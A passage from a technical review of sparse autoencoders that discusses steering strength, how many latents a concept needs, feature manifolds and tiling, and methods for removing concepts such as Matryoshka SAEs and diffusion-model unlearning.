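| 5 | 0.6 | 0.92 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.82 |
| 50 | not included | 0.02 |

The combined weight of the top ten latents rises from 5.5 to 9.1, so pushing them harder may be part of why the style weakens.

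Lei and Yao think the main difficulty is finding the right latents, because the edit worked much better on the prompts they had used to choose them. On those prompts, Cyberpunk and Monet images became neutral, and the other three styles faded considerably. Insufficient strength is a less likely explanation, because before the cap the edit subtracts ten times the weighted contribution, which takes the top latent to minus nine times its original value.

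Lei and Yao's search can miss latents for the cyberpunk style. The style's neon colours, reflections and strong lighting spread over signs, roads and buildings, so many of the relevant latents are active across much of the picture. The search discards any latent active more than 90 per cent of the time, to avoid choosing generic ones, and this can remove latents that carry the style. The better results on the original prompts also fit what Bolik and colleagues found in a language model, where a list of latents from simple examples did not fully carry over to new combinations. A longer list helps only if it includes latents that are active on the new inputs.

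### Pushing harder

Steering usually adds a latent's decoder direction d to the activation, scaled by a typical or maximum value m of that latent and by a steering factor α:

$$x' = x + \alpha\, m\, d$$

Doubling α doubles the added vector but not its effect. One reason is that each layer of a model such as Gemma 2 rescales the activation to a standard length before using it. Suppose the original activation has length 1 and the added vector is at right angles to it. After rescaling to length 1, the two parts have these sizes:

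| Length of the added vector | Steered concept | Original content |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.32 |
| 10 | 0.995 | 0.10 |

Raising the length from 3 to 10 strengthens the concept by about 5 per cent but removes more than two thirds of the remaining original content, so the model has less information about the question. If a concept occupies a curved set of activations, a long push in a straight line can also move the activation outside that set.

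AxBench, a steering test by Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), measures this trade-off. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) used it on 90 SAEs in *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*. A language model rates each steered answer from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept (C), for following the instruction (I) and for fluency (F). The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings:

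$$S = \frac{3}{\frac{1}{C} + \frac{1}{I} + \frac{1}{F}}$$

If moderate steering produces an answer rated 1, 2 and 2, the score is 1.5. Stronger steering may make the concept unmistakable but lower the other two ratings, and an answer rated 2, 1 and 1 scores only 1.2. An answer that ignores the instruction completely scores 0. In their version of the test, Wang and colleagues try six steering factors, choose the best one using five instructions and score it on five others. A low score is therefore unlikely to come from a single badly chosen factor.

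For removal, strength has another limit, since even the hardest clamp misses the inputs on which the chosen latents do not fire.

### Combining several directions

Steering with several latents at once accumulates their side effects as well as their intended effects. Zhou (2026), in *Structural Instability of Feature Composition*, argues that this limits how many directions one can combine, and that the limit grows in proportion to the activation dimension.

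The argument starts with m random unit vectors in n dimensions. An operator adds k of them with positive coefficients. Because the vectors are not exactly orthogonal, the sum has an unwanted component along each of the others. A ReLU latent fires falsely if this component exceeds a bias β, which Zhou assumes is large compared with the component's typical size.

If the operator adds one unit of each direction, the unwanted readings average zero and have a standard deviation of about √(k/n). In 2,304 dimensions, this is 0.1 for 23 directions and 0.2 for 92. The largest of m such readings is roughly √(2 ln m) standard deviations, so preventing false firing requires about

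$$k < \frac{n\,\beta^2}{2 \ln m}$$

This rough estimate uses Zhou's assumptions but is simpler than Zhou's formula. With β = 0.5, the limit is about 30 directions for a dictionary of size 16,384 and 21 for one of size 1,048,576. Doubling the activation dimension would double the limit, while making the dictionary 64 times wider lowers it by only 30 per cent.

Zhou adds that ReLU prevents the unwanted readings from cancelling. Positive and negative readings average zero before ReLU, but ReLU sets the negative ones to zero, so readings with a standard deviation of 0.1 average 0.04 afterwards. Zhou calls this a ratchet, because combining more directions increases the average and nothing reduces it. But 0.04 applies to a ReLU without a bias. With β = 0.5, a reading would have to be more than five standard deviations above zero to get through, so the average would be almost exactly zero. The effect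 is therefore weakest under the large bias that Zhou assumes elsewhere in the argument.

Zhou's own limit comes from the geometry of cones, which describe all the positive combinations of a set of directions. With γ* as the largest safe value of k/n and δ as the ratio m/n, it is

$$\sqrt{\gamma^*} + \sqrt{2(\delta - \gamma^*)\ln\frac{1}{\Delta}} = 1, \qquad \frac{1}{\Delta} \approx \frac{e\,(\delta - \gamma^*)}{\sqrt{2\pi}}$$

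Zhou concludes that the number of directions one can combine is about γ*n. But γ* depends on δ, so dictionary width still affects the result. The formula also has no solution when the dictionary has more than about 1.9 latents per dimension, so it sets no usable limit for any SAE in the earlier table. The narrowest Gemma Scope SAE there has 7.1 latents per dimension, and at that ratio the formula's left-hand side is above 5 for every γ* from 0 to 1.

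Zhou tested the idea on CLEVR, a dataset of artificial images of simple coloured shapes, using features from the vision-language model Qwen-VL. False activity stayed very low until the number of combined features reached a threshold, then rose abruptly. This happened with fewer features than the theory predicts for random directions, which Zhou attributes to correlations between attributes such as colour and shape. The result supports the idea that interference builds up faster among related concepts, but only for one set of very simple scenes.

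Dictionary width probably matters little for steering, because training a wider SAE does not give the network more features. The network processes the added vector through its own features, so the same steering vector causes the same interference whether it came from a dictionary of 16,000 latents or a million. A wider dictionary can still change the outcome by supplying a different vector, which may be better or worse aligned with the concept.

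### Simple baselines and better selection

AxBench's main result was that even simple baselines steered models better than SAEs, and that asking for the concept in the prompt worked best. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) replied in *SAEs Are Good for Steering* that how well SAEs steer depends heavily on choosing the right latents. Amplifying a latent that fires reliably on text about cakes may not make the model write about cakes.

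Arad and colleagues select latents by an output score. To compute it, they find the tokens that a latent's decoder direction should promote, such as "cake" and "baking", then amplify the latent and measure how much those tokens rise in rank and probability. Latents with a low score are poor candidates for steering, even if their descriptions match the concept well.

Wang and colleagues propose another criterion, the change in token confidence, which compares the probability of the model's most likely next token before and after amplifying a latent. If that probability rises from 0.5 to 0.9, its negative logarithm falls from 0.69 to 0.11, a change of −0.59. They rank latents by the absolute value of this change. Unlike the output score, this criterion does not measure whether a latent promotes words related to its concept, so the latents it selects have a strong effect but not necessarily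 the intended one.

The table gives average steering scores for 30 SAEs on each of three models. The highest possible score is 2.

| Selection of latents | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen2.5-3B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.133 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
| Output score | 0.233 | 0.292 | 0.255 |
| Change in token confidence | 0.328 | 0.399 | 0.289 |

Selection by output score raised the average by 70 to 80 per cent, and selection by token confidence more than doubled it. Poor selection therefore explains part of the weak results for SAEs. But the best average is still a fifth of the maximum, and the comparison does not show that SAEs perform as well as prompting or other simple baselines, because it includes none.

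Wang and colleagues report a 52.52 per cent advantage over the output score. This is the average gap, in percentage points, between the two methods' gains over unselected latents. Calculated directly from the table's scores, the advantage is 41, 37 and 13 per cent for the three models. The output score outperformed their method in 3 of the 15 combinations of model and SAE design. Wang and colleagues also tried several subsets of latents for each SAE and kept the one that steered best, which could inflate their scores.

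Selecting latents also changes which concepts the test covers. For each SAE, Wang and colleagues started with 100 latents and used each latent's description as the concept to steer towards, so dropping the weak latents also drops their concepts. The average rises partly because the remaining concepts are easier to steer, which doesn't help someone who needs to control one of the dropped concepts.

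### Interpretability as a guide to steering

Wang and colleagues' main question was whether SAEs with more interpretable latents also steer better. They rated interpretability with SAEBench's automated score, then compared the interpretability and steering scores across all 4,005 possible pairs of their 90 SAEs. They used Kendall's rank coefficient, which is 1 if the two scores give the same order for every pair, −1 if they give opposite orders for every pair, and 0 if they give the same order for half the pairs.

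The coefficient was 0.298, so the more interpretable SAE was also better for steering in about 65 per cent of pairs. The relation was strongest in the sparsest SAEs.

| L0 | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| 50 | 0.54 |
| 80 | 0.35 |
| 160 | 0.18 |
| 320 | 0.18 |
| 520 | −0.22 |
| 820 | −0.05 |

Each row rests on only 15 SAEs, and the 95 per cent interval lies entirely above zero only at an L0 of 50.

After selection by token confidence, the overall coefficient between interpretability and steering score fell to 0.082, which is not clearly different from zero. TopK SAEs were an exception, at 0.47. Wang and colleagues conclude that interpretability and steering diverge most among the latents that steer best. The evidence that the coefficient fell is weaker, since the intervals before selection (0.16 to 0.42) and after it (−0.06 to 0.22) overlap. An earlier version, *Does higher interpretability imply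 better utility?* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), gives a coefficient of −0.069, but it compares interpretability with the percentage gained through selection instead of the final steering score.

All 90 SAEs had 16,384 latents, so the study cannot show whether a wider dictionary improves steering. In SAEBench, interpretability ratings rose with width, but the relation between interpretability and steering is so weak that this gives little reason to expect better steering.

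## How many latents one concept needs

Removal tests usually fix the number of deleted latents in advance instead of deriving it from the concept. Zhang and colleagues worked out how many latents it takes to recognise a concept exactly. That number depends on the concept's shape in activation space, and it can be very different from the number one has to delete to remove the concept.

They treat a concept as a set of inputs, so "dog" is the set of activations from all inputs that contain a dog. A latent also picks out a set, the inputs on which it fires. A group of latents picks out the inputs on which every member fires. The two sets can match in increasingly strict ways:

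- Detection: the whole group fires on every input with the concept. It may fire on other inputs too.
- Separation: the group also never fires together on any other input in the data.
- Approximation: the match holds across the whole activation space, up to an error ε, including regions where the data has no points.

A latent that fires on every input detects every concept, so detecting a concept doesn't show that a latent is specific to it. Approximation matters for new inputs because they may fall in regions that contained no examples when the operator chose the latents.

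The theorems cover ReLU latents whose weights and biases can take any value, so they describe what an SAE could represent. This may be much more than an SAE learns in training.

### One flat boundary or several

A ReLU latent fires when w·x + b is above zero, so it divides activation space along a flat boundary, which is a straight line in two dimensions. A single latent can separate a concept's activations from all others if and only if the convex hulls of the two sets do not overlap. In two dimensions, a set's convex hull is the region inside a rubber band stretched around its points. One latent can therefore separate a cluster that lies to one side of the other activations, but not a cluster in the middle of a ring of them, because the ring's hull contains it.

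Several latents can build a fence around the red cluster, with each one keeping out some of the grey pins. This works if no grey pin lies inside the red band or comes arbitrarily close to it. A flat boundary with all the red pins on one side also has everything inside their band on that side, so no number of latents can exclude a grey pin from there. With C for the concept and D for the rest of the data, the two conditions are

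$$\text{one latent: } \operatorname{conv}(C) \cap \overline{\operatorname{conv}(D)} = \varnothing \qquad\qquad \text{several latents: } \operatorname{conv}(C) \cap \overline{D} = \varnothing$$

where conv(C) is the region inside the rubber band and the bar adds a set's edge to it.

Some concepts fail both tests, such as two red clusters with a grey one between them, or "dogs other than labradors" if labradors lie among the other dogs. Widening the dictionary cannot help as long as one group of ReLU latents has to detect the whole concept.

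In an invented example, the concept is a small cluster at (0, 0), and four other clusters of the same size lie at (2, 0), (−2, 0), (0, 2) and (0, −2). The dictionary has four latents, whose values are 1 − x, 1 + x, 1 − y and 1 + y where these are positive and 0 elsewhere.

| Latents that must fire | Clusters selected | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 − x | Concept and three others | 0.25 | 0.40 |
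| 1 − x, 1 + x | Concept and two others | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 1 − x, 1 + x, 1 − y | Concept and one other | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| All four | Concept only | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Each latent looks nearly useless alone, but together they identify the concept perfectly. Two better-placed latents, 1 − x − y and 1 + x + y, would be enough, because at every neighbour one of them is negative. The number of latents needed therefore depends on which latents the dictionary has as well as on the concept.

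### Round shapes in many dimensions

A fence of flat pieces can follow a curved boundary only approximately. Zhang and colleagues show that a group of latents can approximate a concept as closely as desired only if the concept is convex, meaning that it fills its own rubber band, apart from differences that have zero probability. For a smoothly curved convex shape K in r dimensions, where r is at least 2, some group of m latents achieves

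$$\text{error} \le \text{error of } K + A\,m^{-2/(r-1)}$$

once m is large enough. The first term is the mismatch between K and the concept, and the constant A depends on K, the dimension and how the evaluation weights each region.

For example, a square drawn tightly around a disc has 27 per cent more area than the disc, an octagon has 5.5 per cent more and a 16-sided polygon has 1.3 per cent more. Doubling the number of sides divides the excess by about four, which matches the formula for r = 2. The excess shrinks more slowly in higher dimensions.

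| Dimensions, r | Factor by which m must grow to halve the excess term |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1.4 |
| 3 | 2 |
| 11 | 32 |
| 101 | about 10¹⁵ |

These factors apply to round shapes. A box in 11 dimensions has only 22 flat faces, so 22 latents match it exactly. Nobody knows whether concepts in language models are closer to boxes or balls, so the table is a warning about what can happen, not an estimate for any real concept.

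### Combinations on paper

Groups of latents can also share members, which greatly increases the number of concepts that a dictionary could distinguish. If every concept has its own distinct group of at most q latents from a dictionary of M, then

$$\text{number of concepts} \le \sum_{j=1}^{q} \binom{M}{j}$$

| Largest group, q | Most concepts with 16,384 latents | Fewest latents for a million concepts |
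|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16,384 | 1,000,000 |
| 2 | 134 million | 1,414 |
| 3 | 733 billion | 182 |

The formula understates the need for wide dictionaries because it counts lists of latents, and most lists are useless. Different lists can pick out the same inputs, and many pick out almost none. In a dictionary of 16,384 latents with an L0 of 80, two latents that fire independently at the average rate both fire on about one token in 42,000. In a TopK SAE, the latents in a list longer than k never all fire together.

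Latents that often fire together may still have nothing in common that can be named. Zhang and colleagues took 120 pairs of latents from SAEs for Gemma 2 2B that fired together at least five times as often as chance, and had a language model try to describe the tokens each pair shared. For 37 pairs, the description identified those tokens with an F1 above 0.7. One latent for forms of "add" and another for verbs of arranging and sorting shared a clear set of verbs such as "insert" and "delete". For six pairs, the model found no pattern.

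### Combinations in trained SAEs

Zhang and colleagues tested the theory on artificial clusters in two dimensions, photographs of ten kinds of object, and sentences from Yelp reviews with one to five stars. Other models had converted the photographs into vectors with 768 dimensions and the sentences into vectors with 1,536. For each concept, they ranked an SAE's latents by F1 and measured how well the top N firing together indicated that the concept was present.

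| Concept | SAE | F1 of one latent | F1 of a group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surrounded artificial cluster | ReLU, L0 of 9 | 0.405 | 0.887 (seven latents) |
| Surrounded artificial cluster | TopK, L0 of 7 | 0.441 | 0.958 (three latents) |
| Artificial cluster at the edge | ReLU, L0 of 9 | 0.475 | 0.996 (three latents) |
| Tench, a kind of fish | ReLU | 0.446 | 0.768 (five latents) |
| One-star reviews | ReLU | 0.541 | 0.590 (three latents) |

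The artificial scores come from the best of ten training runs, so a typical run would do worse.

The surrounded cluster behaves as the theory predicts, since no single straight line can isolate it. The cluster at the edge and the tench need a different explanation. A flat boundary separates tench from the other photographs with about one error in 100,000, so one well-placed latent would be enough. The SAE in the table has no such latent, and even five of its latents together are much less accurate. Training rewards reconstruction and sparsity, neither of which requires a latent that separates tench from other photographs. The number of latents a concept "needs" therefore depends in large part on the dictionary that training happened to produce.

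Whether adding latents to a group improves F1 depends on how sparse the SAE is. In very sparse SAEs, adding a second latent usually lowered F1, because each latent covered a different part of the concept and few inputs activated both. In dense SAEs, latents fired so broadly that it took many of them to exclude inputs without the concept. Between these extremes, F1 rose with the first few latents and then fell.

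At a similar L0, wider ReLU SAEs tended to reach their best F1 with fewer latents. The rank correlation between width and the best group size averaged −0.68 for the photographs and −0.40 for the reviews, but the correlation for the reviews had a standard deviation of 0.70 and was sometimes positive. In TopK SAEs, L0 explained between 47 and 81 per cent of the variation in the best group size, the gain from combining latents and the way F1 changed as the group grew, while width explained almost none.

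A smaller best group is not always an improvement. The count is the group size with the highest F1, so it also falls when latents become so specific that adding any second one loses most of the concept. At a fixed L0, each latent in a wider dictionary fires less often on average, which tends to lower the count in this way. The ReLU result could therefore reflect splitting as much as better-placed boundaries.

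For 12 of the 15 photograph and review concepts, a single TopK latent had the best score. Whether a TopK latent fires also depends on the other latents' scores, an advantage that the flat-boundary theorems leave out. Suppose three latents have the scores 1, x + 2 and 2 − x, and k is 2, so only the two highest-scoring latents fire. The first latent fires at x = −2, where the scores are 1, 0 and 4, and at x = 2, where they are 1, 4 and 0, but not at x = 0, where they are 1, 2 and 2. Its firing region has a gap in the middle, which no single ReLU latent could produce.

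Zhang and colleagues also checked the approximation rate on artificial shapes in 4, 8 and 16 dimensions. Boundaries computed directly from the shapes, without an SAE, matched or beat the rate, while the errors of trained SAEs dropped quickly and then levelled off. In two-dimensional data with overlapping clusters, the best ReLU SAE stopped improving after three or four latents, at an error of 0.0235. Well-placed boundaries reached an error of 0.0142, so the shortfall came from the available latents, not the shape of the concepts.

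In another experiment, the SAE's training data included no tench photographs. The best group of ReLU latents still recognised tench with a precision of 0.94, but its recall was only 0.61. An edit that relied on this group would rarely alter the wrong photographs but would miss 39 per cent of those showing tench.

### From firing together to deletion

The theorems describe when latents fire, but deletion depends on what they add to the reconstruction. The five clusters from the earlier example show how much the two can differ. Suppose each latent's decoder direction points the same way as its encoder direction and has length 2/3. At (2, 0), the latent 1 + x has the value 3 and adds (2, 0), the latent 1 − x does not fire, and the two y latents cancel. At (0, 0), all four latents have the value 1 and cancel. The SAE therefore reconstructs all five cluster centres exactly.

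| Cluster | Latents that fire | Activation | After deleting all four latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept | 4 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Neighbour | 3 | (2, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Neighbour | 3 | (0, −2) | (0, 0) |

The four latents detect the concept perfectly, but deleting them leaves the concept where it was and moves all its neighbours to the same point. The example is extreme because the concept sits at the origin, where there is nothing to subtract. But any group that identifies a concept by exclusion has the same weakness, because each of its latents also fires on inputs without the concept. Such a group is better used to decide when to make an edit than deleted as the edit itself.

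A split concept has the opposite problem. In the earlier example, five latents divide French text among them, and exactly one fires on each input. No input makes all five fire, so the group recognises nothing in the sense of the theorems. Removing French still requires deleting all five, because the concept is the union of their firing regions. Zhang and colleagues describe feature splitting as a union of this kind. In their first-letter data, a median of 579 latents in a TopK SAE with about 65,000 latents covered three quarters of the tokens that one latent covered in an SAE with about 4,000. On average, fewer than two of these latents fired on each covered token.

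Rocchi, Fel and Franchi (2025), in *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones*, approach the question from the decoder side. They compare SAEs for image models with concept bottleneck models, classifiers that learn to predict concepts from human labels and then base their decisions on them. In their terms, a dictionary can recover a concept direction v if

$$v = \sum_i \alpha_i d_i, \qquad \alpha_i \ge 0$$

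The directions a dictionary can recover form a cone. With the decoder directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), the cone is a quarter of the plane. It contains (0.6, 0.8), which takes both latents, but not (−1, 0). Adding (−1, −1) to the dictionary extends the cone to the whole plane. A wide dictionary can easily recover the direction of any concept, so Rocchi and colleagues ask whether a small subset of latents is enough. When they varied sparsity and dictionary size, they found that SAEs best matched the human-labelled concepts in a middle range.

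This decoder-side count is closer to the count needed for removal, because it concerns what the latents write, but it doesn't include whether they fire. Deleting a concept requires finding latents that both fire on its inputs and write along its direction, and neither kind of theorem gives the number of those latents.

### Concepts that vary continuously

The concept "dog" could naturally be split into, for example, one piece per breed, but temperature, colour and the year have no natural number of pieces because their values vary continuously. If a model represents a continuous concept like these along a smooth curve or surface, called a manifold, an SAE could divide it at any point.

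Bhalla, Fel and colleagues looked for these shapes in layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, an open language model from Meta (*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, 2026). They filled sentence templates with different values of a concept and plotted the activations along the few directions in which they varied most. Days of the week formed a cycle, and colours lay on a bowl-shaped surface with hue running around it. Moving the activation gradually from the centre of the "Wednesday" examples to the centre of the "Thursday" ones changed the model's predictions smoothly, which suggests that the model uses the shape.

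An SAE can represent a circle in two ways. The first, which Bhalla and colleagues call capture, uses a small fixed group of latents that spans the circle's plane and describes every point on the circle. This would typically take four latents, one for each end of two axes, because latent activations cannot be negative. In the second, which they call tiling, each latent responds to its own short stretch of the circle.

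| | Capture with 4 latents | Tiling with 24 latents |
|---|---|---|
| Latents that describe one point | Up to 2 | 1 or 2 |
| Effect of deleting one latent | Distorts half the circle | Removes one short stretch |
| Latents to delete for the whole concept | 4 | 24 |

Capture is suited to removing a whole concept, such as "day of the week", while tiling is suited to removing a single value, such as "Wednesday", if a tile matches that value.

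A theorem by Bhalla and colleagues gives three conditions for capture: the reconstruction error must be low, k latents must exactly span the k dimensions that contain the manifold, and every pair of decoder directions must have a cosine similarity below 1/(2k − 1). This limit is one third for two dimensions and one ninth for five. A dictionary with separate latents for similar kinds of dog would probably exceed it. Capture is therefore least certain in wide dictionaries, where splitting produces latents with similar directions. The theorem also assumes an ideal method of choosing latent values, which a trained encoder only approximates.

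In artificial data with 48 known shapes in 128 dimensions, TopK SAEs with 512 latents came closest to capture when about four latents were active. Unrelated shapes shared the same latents when fewer were active, while higher numbers led to many redundant latents firing at each point, which the study calls dilution.

The researchers then trained SAEs of five designs on Llama 3.1 8B, with expansion factors of 8 and 16 and between 64 and 256 active latents. For each manifold, they added latents one at a time, each time choosing the one that explained the most of what remained. The explained share kept growing well after the number of latents exceeded the number of dimensions the manifold occupies, so the SAEs had not captured the manifold compactly. The published curve averages over manifolds and designs, so it does not show whether wider SAEs spread a manifold over more latents than narrower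 ones.

Most of the SAEs had some latents that fired on years with the same last digit and others that represented the decade. Deleting either kind would not cleanly remove a single year such as 1987, because deleting the latent for years ending in 7 would also affect 1977 and 1997, and deleting the one for the 1980s would affect the rest of that decade. Removing all years would require finding both kinds of latent.

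Bhalla and colleagues argue that tiling also explains why steering with single latents is often brittle, since each latent's decoder direction is right only near the part of the curve it covers. But they did not compare steering with single latents to steering with whole groups.

### Width spent on curves and surfaces

Tiles could also use up latents that rarer concepts need. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, treat training as the division of a budget. If concept i appears with frequency pᵢ and receives nᵢ of the N latents, the SAE minimises

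$$\sum_i p_i\,L_i(n_i), \qquad \sum_i n_i = N$$

where Lᵢ is the loss that remains on inputs with that concept. The model assumes that every latent serves one concept and that concepts lie in orthogonal subspaces, so it leaves out absorption and hedging.

For a concept that is simply present or absent, one latent removes nearly all the avoidable loss, and adding a second doesn't reduce the loss further. The best use of N latents is therefore to assign one to each of the N most common concepts, which agrees with Anthropic's frequency rule.

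On a manifold, adding a second, tenth or hundredth latent can still lower the loss. For example, an ideal encoder can describe each point on a circle of radius 1 exactly with the two nearest latents. The values of those two latents add up to 1.27 on average with four latents on the circle, 1.05 with eight and 1.006 with 24. The sparsity penalty falls with that sum, so adding latents lowers it quickly at first and then hardly at all. Michaud and colleagues saw the same pattern in trained ReLU SAEs, where the loss on a circle kept falling slightly until the SAE had dozens of latents.

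To see what happens at scale, they assume that the loss on a manifold falls as n^(−β) and that the frequency of the ith most common concept falls as i^(−(1+α)). If every concept is a manifold of this kind, the outcome depends on whether α or β is larger.

| | α smaller than β | β smaller than α |
|---|---|---|
| Total loss falls as | N^(−α) | N^(−β) |
| Number of concepts found grows as | N | N^((1+β)/(1+α)) |

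In the right-hand column, most new latents represent concepts that already have latents. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, a dictionary ten times as wide represents only five times as many concepts.

A single manifold can take up most of an SAE's latents. In one simulation, the most common concept was a manifold and all the others were either present or absent, with α = 0.5. When β was much smaller than α, an SAE with 100 million latents found only 3 million concepts. A β of 0.1 gives roughly this result. When the manifold already has 97 million latents, adding one more lowers the loss by as much as a first latent for the concept ranked about 3.3 millionth, and by more than a first latent for any rarer concept.

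Michaud and colleagues leave open whether real SAEs behave this way, because nobody knows α or β for a language model. Their experiments give mixed evidence. When they trained SAEs on points at a fixed distance from the centre of a sphere, the loss for spheres in the higher dimensions kept falling up to at least 10,000 latents. For six to eight dimensions, β was about 0.05. But when the distance varied between 0.5 and 2, as it would if a concept can be weak or strong, the loss levelled off at about two latents per dimension, which is the number needed for capture. They consider this the strongest argument against the harmful case.

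A likely reason is that a ReLU tile needs a threshold, which suits only one activation strength. Suppose a latent fires within 15 degrees of its direction when the activation has length 1. At length 2, it fires within 61 degrees, and at length 0.5 it never fires. TopK latents with zero biases avoid this problem, because doubling an activation doubles all the scores and leaves the ranking unchanged. Michaud and colleagues tested ReLU and JumpReLU, so their reassuring result may not extend to TopK.

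They estimated α from the rate at which firing frequencies decline in two Gemma Scope SAEs. The exponents were −0.74 and −0.57, from which they infer an α of about 0.5 to 0.7. Under their own definition, however, the exponent equals −(1 + α), so α would be about −0.26 and −0.43. A decline this slow would favour new concepts over further tiling. The estimate is weak either way, because splitting and absorption change how often latents fire.

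If thousands of latents tiled one low-dimensional manifold, many decoder directions should be almost parallel. This was rare in Gemma Scope SAEs for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Some of the SAEs had between 10 and 100 latents with a near-duplicate (similarity above 0.97). In the SAE that Michaud and colleagues examined, the near-duplicates were all dead. This is good evidence against dense tiling of curves, but weaker evidence against dense tiling of manifolds with more dimensions. By a rough estimate, 10,000 latents spread evenly over a sphere in seven dimensions would have nearest neighbours at a similarity of only about 0.9.

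In Llama 3.1 8B, manifolds occupy more latents than are needed to capture them, even though real concepts presumably vary in strength. But the results don't suggest that manifolds take up most of a dictionary. Tiling is therefore a well-supported reason why removing one concept can require deleting many latents, but only a possible reason why wide dictionaries lack rare concepts.

### Finding every tile

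Removing a tiled concept requires finding latents that may have little in common individually. Grouping latents by similar decoder directions works poorly, because tiles on opposite sides of a circle point in opposite directions. Bhalla and colleagues instead look at which latents fire together, using the Ising model from physics. The model assigns each pair of latents a coupling, which accounts for how often each fires and for the influence of all the other latents. The coupling is positive if the two tend to fire together and negative if one tends to exclude the other. Capture should produce positive couplings within a group, and tiles that rarely overlap should produce strong negative ones, so couplings of either sign can reveal a group.

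Bhalla and colleagues compared five measures of relatedness on three latents each for colours, days and temperature. Ising couplings and the probability that one latent fires given another separated the three groups most clearly, while similarity of decoder directions failed to separate them. The test was very small, with only nine latents. Without labels, the method also found groups for temperature, colours and political bias in one of the Llama SAEs, along with an unexpected group for uncertainty in scientific measurements. Bhalla and colleagues still call such grouping unreliable, since latents that respond to several things make the couplings less clear.

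Retraining the SAE may also change the tiles. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, describe an SAE as covering a curved surface with flat patches, and give conditions under which every training run should find the same patches. The reconstruction must be accurate, the data must cover the surface densely, and concepts that occur together must have sufficiently distinct directions and occur in varied combinations. Ordinary SAEs often don't meet these conditions. Nelson and colleagues also prove that for some dictionaries, two encoders can reconstruct the data equally well while activating different latents on the same input. A list of tiles therefore applies only to one trained SAE, and anyone who retrains it, even at the same width, has to search for the tiles again.

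## Removing a concept without a wider dictionary

A wider dictionary gives some rare concepts a latent of their own, but it also divides common concepts among several latents and leaves general latents with exceptions. Researchers have therefore tried changing other parts of the procedure, such as the loss, the labels, the training data and the edit. Some methods use no dictionary.

### Nested dictionaries

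Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, train SAEs of several sizes at once inside a single dictionary. If the sizes are 1,000, 4,000 and 16,000, the first 1,000 latents have to reconstruct the activation by themselves, and so do the first 4,000 and the full 16,000. The name comes from Russian dolls. *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders* (2025) writes the loss as

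$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \sum_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \left\lVert x - \left(W_{\text{dec}}^{1:m} f(x)_{1:m} + b_{\text{dec}}\right)\right\rVert_2^2 + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}$$

where 𝓜 is the set of sizes, 1:m means the first m latents, and 𝓛_aux is an auxiliary term, usually one that revives dead latents. The trainer can fix the sizes in advance or draw new ones at random for each batch.

The two-latent example of absorption shows why this protects general latents. Here f₁ is "starts with S", f₂ is "short", and δ is the share of f₁ that the "short" latent has taken over. In the full dictionary, the reconstruction error does not penalise absorption. But if an inner dictionary contains only the S latent, it reconstructs f₁ + f₂ as (1 − δ)f₁, with a squared error of 1 + δ², which is smallest when there is no absorption. Absorption still reduces the sparsity penalty by λδ, so the total loss is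 lowest at δ = λ/2. With λ = 0.4, deleting the S latent leaves 0.2 units of S in "short", compared with a full unit in the ordinary SAE.

This protection works only when the general latent belongs to an inner dictionary and the specific one does not, so two latents that enter at the same size can still absorb from each other. The inner dictionaries are also narrow SAEs, which makes them prone to hedging, and the full dictionary has to use any mixed decoder directions they learn. Matryoshka training therefore probably trades some absorption for hedging. Reconstruction can also be worse, because latents that must work at every size can at best match latents trained only for the full size.

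*Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) adds that Matryoshka SAEs are not guaranteed to learn the same general latents across training runs or levels of sparsity. It also reports that they achieve the best or nearly the best results on targeted concept removal. Those results come from SCR and TPP, the two scores that Chanin advises against using, so the low absorption rate of Matryoshka SAEs is better evidence in their favour.

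### One labelled concept, one latent

Labels offer a more direct way to keep a concept from splitting across latents. Most of the work on this uses image generators, where the prompt supplies the label. The usual test is UnlearnCanvas, a set of prompts that combine 20 objects with 50 artistic styles. After an edit, image classifiers check how often the target is gone and how often the other objects and styles are still recognisable. The usual baseline is SAeUron (Cywiński and Deja, 2025), which trains an SAE on Stable Diffusion without labels and removes the target by multiplying its latents by a negative number.

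Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues (2026), in *SAEmnesia*, start from such an SAE and assign each concept to the latent that responds to it most specifically. They then continue training with an extra loss for every concept present in the prompt:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CA}} = -\log \sigma(v_c)$$

Here v_c is the value of the assigned latent before the top k are selected, and σ is the logistic function. A value of 0 gives a loss of 0.69 and a value of 3 gives a loss of 0.05, so training pushes the latent to fire strongly whenever its concept is present. A second term penalizes object latents and style latents for firing together, and a sparsity penalty suppresses the other latents. To remove a concept, the operator multiplies the one latent assigned to it by a negative number wherever that latent's value is above average.

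For "flowers", this training raised the highest specificity score of any latent from 0.017 to 0.040. It also made removal easier to tune, because SAEmnesia requires a search over only 7 multipliers, while SAeUron must also search over 30 possible numbers of latents, for 210 combinations in total. After nine objects had been removed in sequence, SAEmnesia's removal accuracy was 92.4 per cent, against 64 per cent for SAeUron. Its accuracy on everything that should have stayed was also higher, at 60.9 per cent against 48.4, but still low, so removing nine latents that each looked specific did a lot of damage to other concepts.

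Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangled Sparse Representations for Concept-Separated Diffusion Unlearning*, object that one latent per concept is too restrictive when a concept combines several features. Their method, SAEParate, lets a concept use many latents but trains different concepts to use different ones. It treats the latent values for an image as a vector and compares these vectors by cosine similarity. For one image i and another image j of the same concept, the loss is

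$$-\log \frac{\exp(u_i \cdot u_j/\tau)}{\sum_{k \ne i} \exp(u_i \cdot u_k/\tau)}$$

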